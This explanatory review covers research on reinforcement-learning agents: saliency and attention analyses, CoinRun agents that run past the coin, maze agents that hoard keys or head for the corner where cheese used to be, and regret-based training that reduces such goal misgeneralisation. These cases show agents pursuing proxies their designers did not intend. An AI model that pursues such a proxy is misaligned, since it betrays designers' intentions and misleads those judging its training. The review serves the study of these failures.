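A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the learned connections in image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards, and checking whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed both tests, but two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps when the connections were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without learning anything.

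LRP has a similar weakness. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that the version Beylier and colleagues used for Pong and Breakout produces maps that hardly depend on the later layers of a deep network, although these layers determine the final answer. This version keeps only positive contributions at each layer, so working back through the layers amounts to multiplying a series of tables that contain no negative numbers. As the series gets longer, the result settles into a single pattern, and changing the starting score changes only the pattern's overall strength. In a 16-layer network, LRP produced nearly identical maps to explain why a picture might be a Persian cat and why it might be a King Charles spaniel.

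This is a serious problem when using LRP to explain a particular decision, but less so when comparing the Pong agents. A method whose output doesn't depend on the later layers should tend to hide differences between agents, and it can't easily create a difference that matches their rewards. The problem also gets worse with depth, and the Pong networks are shallow, with three convolutional layers followed by one hidden layer. Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradients, a smoothed version of gradients and blurring. The agents' preference for one ball or the other still appeared, but was weaker. With these methods, more than 60% of the saliency fell on the background, and the agent's displayed score also received more weight than with LRP.

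Researchers still disagree about what failing a randomisation test means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the pictures used. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, even Guided Backpropagation passed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that this version of LRP is insensitive to randomised connections but argues that it can still reliably identify which parts of a picture would affect the network's output if covered.

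A saliency map that passes every technical test may still lead people to the wrong explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested explanations that saliency maps of Atari agents seemed to support. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its play. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward, between 0.04 and 0.27.

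The researchers' other tests also failed to support intuitive readings of saliency. In Amidar, they found no relationship between how close enemies were and how salient they were, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they came closer. Moving the enemies also made no difference. In Breakout, saliency did not reliably follow a gap in the bricks when the researchers moved it, although the gap's high saliency had suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it.

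Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game. Beylier and colleagues did this most directly by recolouring the bricks. Their two-ball test is weaker because it measured behaviour without changing what the agents attended to, but its results could still have contradicted the saliency maps. No one has similarly tested the claim that the distractor agents misallocated their attention, and attending to the extra ball may have helped them.

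### Three self-driving cars

Benabdelouahad and colleagues used agents with a built-in attention layer instead of saliency maps. At each moment, the network receives 280 pieces of information about the car, other road users, traffic lights, the shape of the road and the planned route. The attention layer gives each piece a weight, and the researchers totalled the weights for each category while the agents drove through scenarios based on recordings of real traffic.

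The three agents had the same design and training data but different rewards. The basic agent lost a point for colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. The minimal agent also gained 0.2 points for progress along its route and lost 0.2 for leaving it. The complete agent had all of these, plus a reward for comfort and penalties for speeding and getting dangerously close to other road users.

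| | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for following the route | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for getting too close | No | No | Yes |
| Attention to route waypoints | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Attention to road geometry | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Scenarios tested | 3 | 50 | 50 |

Route waypoints are 10 of the 280 inputs, so they would get 3.6% of the weight if the agent attended to every input equally. The large difference between the basic and minimal agents is what one would expect if rewarding an agent for following the route made the route more important.

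An attention weight is a poor guide to how much reward a feature brings. The complete agent received exactly the same reward for following the route as the minimal agent, yet gave the waypoints half as much weight. This doesn't fit the claim by Benabdelouahad and colleagues that attention to the route follows the amount of navigation reward. The weights must add up to one, so any reward that increases attention to one thing reduces attention to something else. But little of the weight lost by the waypoints went to the road users that the complete agent had to keep away from. Their share was 5.6%, compared with 4.2% for the minimal agent, while the share for road geometry was 9.4 percentage points higher.

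### The "vigilance prior"

The complete agent's penalty for getting too close was

−0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC / 1.5)

where TTC is the time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit another road user if both kept their current speed and direction. The penalty is zero when this time is 1.5 seconds or more, and grows as it gets shorter.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues expected this agent to watch other road users more closely even when there was no danger, a tendency they call a "vigilance prior". They looked at calm periods, in which the time to collision was above 2.4 seconds and the penalty was therefore zero. In 16 of the 26 scenarios with enough calm driving to compare, the complete agent attended more to other road users than the minimal agent did. In those 16, it gave them 151% more weight on average, and the difference was present from the start of the drive.

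The evidence is weaker than it appears from the 151% average, which leaves out the ten scenarios where the difference was absent or went the other way. If neither agent were more vigilant, the complete agent would still come out ahead in 16 or more of the 26 scenarios about one time in six. Some percentages are also large because the starting values are tiny. In the scenario with a 564% difference, the shares were 4.2% and 0.6%.

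Watching other cars during calm periods is good driving under this reward, because the penalty is zero at those times but still in force, and could apply again within a second or two. The vigilance prior is therefore not a bias that persists after its reward has gone.

The complete agent's attention to other road users also tended to rise with collision risk in the 31 scenarios where risk varied enough to measure. The average correlation within a scenario was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.44). Pooling the moments from all scenarios gave a correlation of only 0.09, because some scenarios are riskier than others throughout, which obscures the relationship within each one. In five scenarios, attention rose with risk in the complete agent but fell in the minimal one.

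Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that only reward could have caused these reversals, because the agents had the same design, data and random starting point. However, once the agents act differently, they have different experiences, and chance can send their learning in different directions. The researchers analysed only one trained network for each reward. They trained the complete agent themselves and got the other two from the team that had developed the driving software. Because the agents drove differently, they weren't always reacting to the same traffic, even in the same scenario. The figures for the basic agent come from just three scenarios, and it crashed in two of them.

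Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents from five different random starting points, and the resulting saliency maps had an average correlation of 0.92. This is some evidence that chance differences in training have little effect on what an agent attends to. But these were Atari agents, and attention weights in a driving network may vary more. Training several agents for each driving reward would be the best way to find out.

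### Does the driving depend on the weights?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights reveal which words matter to networks that classify text or answer questions about it. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance, gradients and the effect of leaving the word out. The agreement was modest in most of the networks. They also searched for different attention weights that would give the same answer. One network had given the word "waste" a large weight when it judged a film review to be negative. Moving most of the weight to the word "was" produced the same judgement with the same confidence.

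Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this test gave the researchers too much freedom. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking that any network would learn to produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to give the same answers with different weights, they could not change the weights as much. They also found that some of the tasks hardly required attention, because networks that gave every word equal weight did almost as well. They recommend training the same network from several random starting points to measure how much its weights vary by chance, a comparison missing from the driving study.

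Benabdelouahad and colleagues respond to this debate by claiming only that reward affects how attention is distributed, leaving open whether that distribution explains the agents' decisions. This defence is reasonable, but their result supports acquisition only if the attention weights reflect what controls the driving. The three agents might have relied on the route to a similar extent despite their different weights. The researchers could test this by shifting the waypoints slightly to one side. If the weights reflect what the agents use, the shift should push the minimal agent furthest off course, followed by the complete agent and then the basic agent.

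Jain and Wallace's results give some reason to expect that the weights would pass such a test. They found that attention weights agreed much better with other measures in simple networks, which process each word separately before the attention layer, than in recurrent networks, which first mix in information from neighbouring words. The driving agents' attention layer also comes early, before the network combines information from different parts of the scene. But it feeds into four more layers, any of which could reduce the influence of a heavily weighted input.

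### Nobody took the reward away

The Pong study is good evidence for acquisition, because agents with different rewards differed in both their saliency maps and the balls they chose. The driving study also supports acquisition, but it used far fewer agents and did not test their behaviour. Neither study provides evidence about persistence, because the researchers measured every agent's attention under the reward it had trained with.

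Another of Beylier and colleagues' tasks, in which a simulated arm parks a remote-control car, comes closest in either study to a change of reward. Early in training, most of the reward came from moving the arm towards the joystick, and the agents relied increasingly on sensing the arm's position. Once they could reach the joystick, more of the reward came from parking the car, and they came to rely more on vision. Their attention evidently followed the reward they were earning at the time. But the reward for reaching never stopped, so it is unclear how long the agents would have kept attending to the arm without that reward.

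Zhang and Cao (2026), in *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, did change the conditions, using a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. They gave it a memory of recent goal locations, modelled on selection history in people. When 70% of the goals appeared on the left, the agent drifted an average of 39 pixels to the left while waiting for the next one. When goals became equally likely on both sides, the drift disappeared. However, the researchers set the memory's strength and how quickly it faded, and the agent had learned to move by copying demonstrations. The experiment shows how designers can build a temporary bias into an agent, but it doesn't show whether reward would produce such a bias or how long a reward-produced bias would last.

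The Pong games would suit a proper test of persistence well. Researchers could stop rewarding agents for the extra ball, continue training them, and compare them with agents that were never rewarded for it, keeping the ball's movements the same throughout. If the previously rewarded agents still favoured the extra ball more than the others did, any points they lost by chasing it would also be evidence of steering.

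## CoinRun agents ignored the coin, and other agents hoarded keys

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the thing that brings reward turns up somewhere new, which neither the Pong study nor the driving study shows. They used CoinRun, the video game in which agents learned to run right instead of going for the coin. Their report was an early version of Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralisation, and as far as the team knew, nobody had demonstrated the problem in trained agents before.

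### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level, and the coin is at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent. Touching the coin ends the level and gives the only reward.

Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then tested them on new levels where the coin lay in a random but reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

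An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so counting collected coins greatly understates the failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a crude policy that always moved right, with random jumps. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding lava and monsters, which let it travel further. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and jumped against it indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

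Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their own CoinRun agent, which earned almost the same reward as before. If the agent had been steering towards coins, hiding them should have lowered its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a related test of intention, based on the idea that an agent going to the end to get the coin should stop doing so when the coin is right in front of it. An agent trained with coins in many places did stop, but the standard agent carried on to the end.

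Small changes to training fixed the problem. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, and the more often the coin was placed randomly, the less often the agents ran to the end without it. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), 2% was enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in this game. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in only the last fifth of the level, and it still went on to collect coins wherever they were.

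### Is running right a goal?

Saying that the agent "wants" to reach the end attributes a goal to it. The team's formal definition is meant to settle when that is justified, based on whether the record of the agent's behaviour, τ, is more probable if the agent was pursuing some goal, p_agt(τ), than if it was a "device" without one, p_dev(τ).

Since nobody knows in advance which goal the agent has, the first probability averages over many candidates:

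p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

R is a possible reward function, and η(R) is the weight it gets before anyone has seen the agent act. p_ε(τ | R) is the probability that a policy pursuing R would produce the record τ if it acted randomly a fraction ε of the time. The integral allows for any amount of randomness. p_dev(τ) is a similar average over devices.

In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues tested the definition on paths they had generated in a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths led reliably to the goal's old position. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced them, the same as for paths to the goal's new position. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route scored 0.07. The definition therefore separated a wrong goal from a lost skill in these artificial examples. In a larger game, the calculation quickly becomes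 intractable, and sensible weights for all the possible goals are hard to choose. The team's description of the CoinRun agents uses a looser standard, that a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps to predict its behaviour.

By that standard, "reach the end of the level" was slightly wrong. The team gave one agent levels with an end wall it could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. "Move right" predicts this better, but it sounds more like a habit than a goal. A device that avoided obstacles and otherwise pressed right would produce much of the same play. CoinRun is clear evidence that a skilled agent can ignore what its designers rewarded, but weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at something else.

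### A network that could detect coins

A network trained with the coin always at the end of the level can still learn to recognise it, so the agents may have ignored the coin even though their networks could detect it. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already examined a CoinRun network trained this way and found a feature in the third of its five convolutional layers that responded strongly to coins. Using an attribution method, which divides a network's output among the things that contributed to it, they found that coins tended to raise the network's estimate of its chance of success. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall briefly raised that estimate from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network misidentified it as a coin.

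But attribution can't establish how much the coin mattered. Every level ended with both a coin and a long wall, and Hilton and colleagues point out that a network could divide the credit between them in many ways. If its estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or three for the coin and minus one for the wall, and its predictions would be the same.

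Removing a feature is a better test of whether the network uses it. When the researchers edited the network's connections to hide saws from it, the share of levels it failed by hitting a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the network used the feature to avoid saws. The researchers made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

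Their network was smaller than those in the moved-coin experiments, trained for about 2 billion steps instead of 200 million, and played the original version of CoinRun, which displays the agent's speed in the corner of the screen. The team that had moved the coin later ran this published network in its modified game, and the network also ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The modified game doesn't show the agent's speed, so the test changed more than the coin's position. Even so, the network apparently behaved like the others despite having a coin detector.

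In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues also tested what their own network had learned about the coin. A PPO agent has two outputs, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

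The critic's value estimates were also a poor guide to what the actor would do. They were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, but the actor ran through the wall when it could. Reward had become linked to the wall in the critic and to a direction of movement in the actor, but not to the coin in either.

### More keys than chests

In CoinRun, the agent could do perfectly in training by always going to the end of the level. The team's other main example is a maze game in which the unintended goal, collecting keys, was only a step towards the intended one, opening chests. Each chest takes one key to open, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

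Koch and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Hoarding keys is a milder failure than running past the coin, because the agent can still open the chests afterwards, so hoarding only delays the reward. With the discount factor used in these experiments, 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour reduces the value of the remaining chest by about 5%. But sometimes the agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the top right corner of the screen, where the game displays the keys the agent is carrying.

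This looks a lot like sign-tracking, in which a rat gnaws at a lever that signals food. The agent could also simply have mistaken the pictures of keys for real ones. They look alike, and a full display was probably unfamiliar because the agent rarely had reason to carry many keys at once in training.

### Rewarded objects and rewarded movements

The agent's key collecting fits the hypothesis that reward history biases what an agent pursues. Keys had led to reward throughout training, and the agent kept collecting them even when extra keys no longer did. This is evidence of steering because the agent chose to collect the keys and lost reward by doing so.

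The key hoarding is weak evidence of persistence, because the agent had stopped learning before the test. Keys also still had some value, since the agent needed one for each chest. It never had to learn in training when to stop collecting them, just as the shield-gathering agent trained on short episodes had little chance to learn what to do once the monsters were gone. The key-hoarding agent may have overused a sensible rule, in which case past reward need not have made keys especially attractive to it.

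A version with two colours of key would separate these explanations. Suppose that in training, red keys opened chests worth ten points and blue keys opened chests worth one, and that the test mazes had spare keys of both colours but no chests left to open. An agent that had only failed to learn when to stop should collect both colours equally. If it took longer detours for red keys, the size of the past reward would explain the difference. Psychologists make the same comparison between high-reward and low-reward colours, but Koch and colleagues used only one kind of key.

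The coin is a problem for the simple hypothesis that objects paired with reward become attractive. In training, the agent touched the coin just before every reward, so the coin was more closely linked to reward than most colours are to money in the human experiments. People in those experiments look at a colour that signals a large reward even when they lose the money by looking, but the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, and the coin didn't raise its critic's estimates.

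One reply is that moving right had a reward history too. The agent's update rule strengthens whatever helped produce a rewarded action, and the agent could reach every coin by dodging obstacles and moving right, whether or not it used the sight of the coin. Similarly, people learn little about a colour's value when the task gives them no reason to attend to it. On this view, reward history explains the agent's behaviour well, but it strengthened a way of moving.

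That reply saves the hypothesis, but the hypothesis alone can't predict which goal an agent will pursue. The coin, the wall and the movement were all present when reward arrived, so it is compatible with an agent that pursued any of them. Predicting which one an agent will follow requires some further principle, such as how easily the network learns each of them.

Koch and colleagues suggest that the CoinRun agents learned to move as far right as possible because that goal is simple in terms of actions. They think the same preference for simplicity explains why their maze agents went to the corner where the cheese used to be. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, gives a geometrical reason to expect this preference. If a network has three adjustable numbers, the networks that would pursue a goal fixing one of them form a surface, while those that would pursue a goal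 fixing two form only a line. Training is more likely to land on the surface. The post presents this as an intuition and reports no experiments, and a commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. Koch and colleagues suggest that frequency, rather than simplicity, explains the key hoarding, because collecting keys was a less sparse goal than opening chests.

### Levels that separate the two goals

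Simplicity and reward history can explain which goal an agent picks up, but not why training didn't correct the choice. Training couldn't correct it in CoinRun because both goals always earned the same reward, as they did for the sphere-visiting agent.

Armstrong and colleagues showed that resolving the ambiguity takes little extra information. Their method, a proprietary algorithm called ACE from the company Aligned AI, explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. By comparing these levels with the training levels, it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A version that pursued both goals, with no human input, got the coin in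 65.4%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalised in a theorem the idea that training seldom separates the goals. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal can fall well short on the true one. A level is distinguishing if the coin is halfway along, but not if it is at the end. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share afterwards, and C the amount by which a policy can fall short on each of them. Scores run from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes that training may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible.

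The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training can stop at a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal and later falls short on the true goal by more than βC. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. For example, suppose 1% of training levels and all later levels are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than 0.8 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is at most 0.01, so training can stop there if the tolerance is at least 0.01, but its average loss afterwards is more than 0.8.

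In the original CoinRun experiment α was zero, so even perfect training could have produced either an agent that ignored coins or one that pursued them. The theorem doesn't determine which. That depends on the network's inductive biases, where simplicity or reward history might matter.

The second theorem concerns a different way of training, which aims to minimise the agent's worst regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets:

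G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the highest expected score any policy could get there and the agent's own expected score. During training, an adversary picks the levels where this gap is largest. If the agent ignores the coin, those are the levels where the coin is away from its usual place, so the adversary will keep choosing them until the agent learns to go for it.

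By the theorem, a policy within ε of the best result against this adversary loses at most ε on average under any later mix of levels. Because a policy can see which level it is in, one exists that plays every level perfectly, with no regret. The best achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, so a policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on whatever levels it meets.

The adversary has to select levels for high regret instead of low scores because some levels are impossible. If it selected for low scores, it could fill training with impossible mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them. An impossible level has no regret because even the best policy scores zero.

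The guarantee holds only if the adversary can create or find distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them. The designers don't need to know what the proxy goal is.

### How well regret-based training worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both theorems in three small maze games, using a network and a learning rule similar to those in the CoinRun experiments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, then tested every agent on distinguishing levels only. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the fixed mix. Regret-based training kept a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. Its most advanced version, ACCEL, also made small changes to these levels to produce similar ones.

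| Game | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed by ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share tested if it knew the exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training if it had to estimate it |

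Ordinary training failed when distinguishing levels were rare, as the first theorem allows. The threshold ranged from 10% in two of the mazes to 2% or less in CoinRun, and the theorem doesn't predict it. Much longer training made agents slightly more robust in the dish game, which makes sense if longer training reduces ε.

In most cases the adversary worked as intended, choosing distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the mix, but it did not in keys and chests. The researchers estimated regret without knowing the best possible score on a level, using the highest score the agent had achieved there instead. The distinguishing mazes had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent was unlikely to get a high score by chance. Its best score on them stayed low, so its regret looked small and the adversary chose other levels.

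The methods also needed some distinguishing levels to start from. Without any, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes to levels could create them, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner.

These results are good evidence that a major cause of goal misgeneralisation is how rarely agents train in situations that separate the intended goal from its proxy. They are weaker evidence about attention, because the researchers didn't measure what their agents relied on before or after regret-based training. An agent that learned to reach the cheese may have stopped responding to the corner, or it may still head there when no cheese is in sight.

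Regret-based training also changes the agent's reward history. On levels where the cheese is away from the corner, the agent earns a reward for reaching the cheese but nothing for going to the corner. If past reward had made the corner attractive, these levels would weaken the attraction, much as unrewarded trials can weaken value-driven capture in people. The method's success therefore fits both explanations. Distinguishing between them would require comparing two groups of agents that saw the same share of distinguishing levels but had earned different amounts for following the proxy.

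One result suggests that an agent can have both goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze. Agents trained with a larger share of distinguishing levels, or with a better training method, could reach the cheese in more of those positions. The researchers mapped only one of the eight agents they had trained in each way, but the maps suggest that agents shift gradually from the corner to the cheese. An agent partway through that shift would be a good one to test for feature reliance. Researchers could change how the cheese looks and see in which positions the agent then fails to reach it.

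## What maze agents respond to: colour, shape and cheese

Langosco and colleagues tested which features of a goal an agent relies on by changing how the goal looked after training. They trained the agent in a maze to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that the agent couldn't rely on its position. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 test runs, excluding runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This would be goal misgeneralisation if the designers had wanted the agent to find lines.

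Whenever the agent reached something yellow in training, it also reached something line-shaped, and it earned the same 10 points for both. Reward history therefore can't explain a preference for one over the other. The obvious alternative explanation is feature strength, because colour is already present in the pixels, whereas a network has to learn to recognise shape.

### A thousand agents and a yellow line

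Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, and this erased the red line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent often couldn't have chosen the line because it was missing from the picture.

The researchers built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with no dead ends and with objects that never vanished. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

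The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. A typical trained agent reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for one moving at random. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because neither line was yellow.

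The explanation seems to lie in how the agent receives colour. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel or both. On a black background, its choice of channel determines what it can see at test:

| Choice at test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
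|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line or green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds to test this explanation. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if they relied on the green channel. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

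The strength of a feature depends on its surroundings as well as on the network. In the original game, the background colours are unevenly spread across the three colour channels, which can make an object easier to detect in one channel than in another. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

Many agents had probably learned something about shape as well as which colour channel to use. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent using only that channel should have no preference between them, yet many agents preferred the line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which also suggests a response to shape.

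In a further experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralisation, since the line was visible in only one channel. But when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers could not explain this split. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so that channel alone can't determine the choice. Shape may have attracted some agents to the line, while others may have avoided it because they had never seen a goal containing green.

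### The same training, a different preference

Chance evidently decided much of what each agent relied on. To see how much chance could matter, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels. Only one of them both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. One of the 100 agents trained on a red line competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green, although it had never been rewarded for finding anything blue. Someone who trained and tested only that agent might have drawn the wrong conclusion about what such training produces.

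The differences between agents don't rule out a role for reward, because changing the seed also changed the training mazes. If an agent's first few successes happen to depend on the green channel, the update rule strengthens its response to green. This makes further successes through green more likely and leaves less for the agent to learn from the red channel. Small differences in early experience would then grow, even though the same rule linked the line to reward for every agent. Researchers could test this by varying the starting weights while keeping the mazes the same, and then doing the reverse.

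Image classifiers vary in a similar way. Ritter, Barrett and Santoro (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that their networks generally preferred shape to colour. But the strength of this preference varied greatly between networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy, and it fluctuated while a single network was training. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), however, reports a consistent order of preference across quite different designs. The two findings are compatible if networks are more likely to prefer stronger features, and chance decides between features of similar strength, such as the red and green channels. Brown and Young later trained agents in two stages, in mazes that used red, green and blue. Each of these colours is confined to one channel, which avoids the ambiguity of yellow.

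### Shortcut learning

Preferring one of two equally useful features is an example of a wider problem called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training examples and on new examples of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes.

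That result depended on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in a picture, couldn't have taken this shortcut. They also recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart by sight but were actually smelling the paint.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might use a feature. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Availability is close to what this comparison calls feature strength. The researchers generated examples with two features, trained networks on them, and calculated

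bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best possible classifier

where "reliance" means how much more the answers follow the more available feature than the other one. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. If its signal was strong enough, they preferred it even when it was the less reliable guide. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the answer, simply making the circle larger could have this effect.

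Deeper networks were more biased, while purely linear ones showed little bias. In the earlier calculation, a linear network gave one feature 0.8 of the credit and the other 0.2, but those features always appeared together, so nothing could correct the split. Hermann and colleagues' features sometimes disagreed, which allowed a linear network to learn to weight them properly. Nonlinear networks trained on the same data stayed biased.

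*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that a network's design affects which features it relies on. Its experiments used pictures that combined a simple image tile and a complex one, either of which was enough to give the right answer. Standard networks relied mostly on the simple tile, a handwritten digit. With the same training examples and correct answers, changing only the activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input) could shift this reliance towards either tile. However, the change did not eliminate shortcuts, and with enough training the networks came to rely mainly on simple features.

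A network may also learn a feature without appearing to use it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reanalyses a 2020 experiment with similar pictures, each pairing a digit with a car or truck. Replacing the vehicle had not changed the networks' answers, so they seemed to have ignored it. But the most important components of what the networks had learned did respond to the vehicles. The CoinRun network that could detect coins but ran past them may be a similar case.

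More data can correct a shortcut, but only if the data contain a reason to. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to finding the shortest description of a set of examples:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + cost of describing the data, given the rule

Suppose a complex rule takes 40 more units to describe than a simple one, and correcting each example that the simple rule gets wrong takes 5 units. The complex rule gives a shorter total description once there are more than eight such exceptions, which takes about 800 examples if 1% of them are exceptions. If there are no exceptions, as in the yellow-line maze, the simple rule gives the shorter description however much data there is. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the order their theory predicted. Their networks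 learned from labelled examples, so the theory may not apply directly to agents, but it fits the finding that maze agents needed a certain share of levels that separated the two goals.

A feature's strength is hard to measure separately from training history. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose when it predicted the right answer more often. Researchers who estimate a feature's strength from how readily a trained network picks it up may therefore be measuring partly what the network learned in training.

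### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

In experiments like these, researchers infer what a network uses from its answers. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, instead examined the internal workings of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

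The researchers ran the agent in 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner forked. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They then used three distances to predict its choice: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese in steps. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner or the fork.

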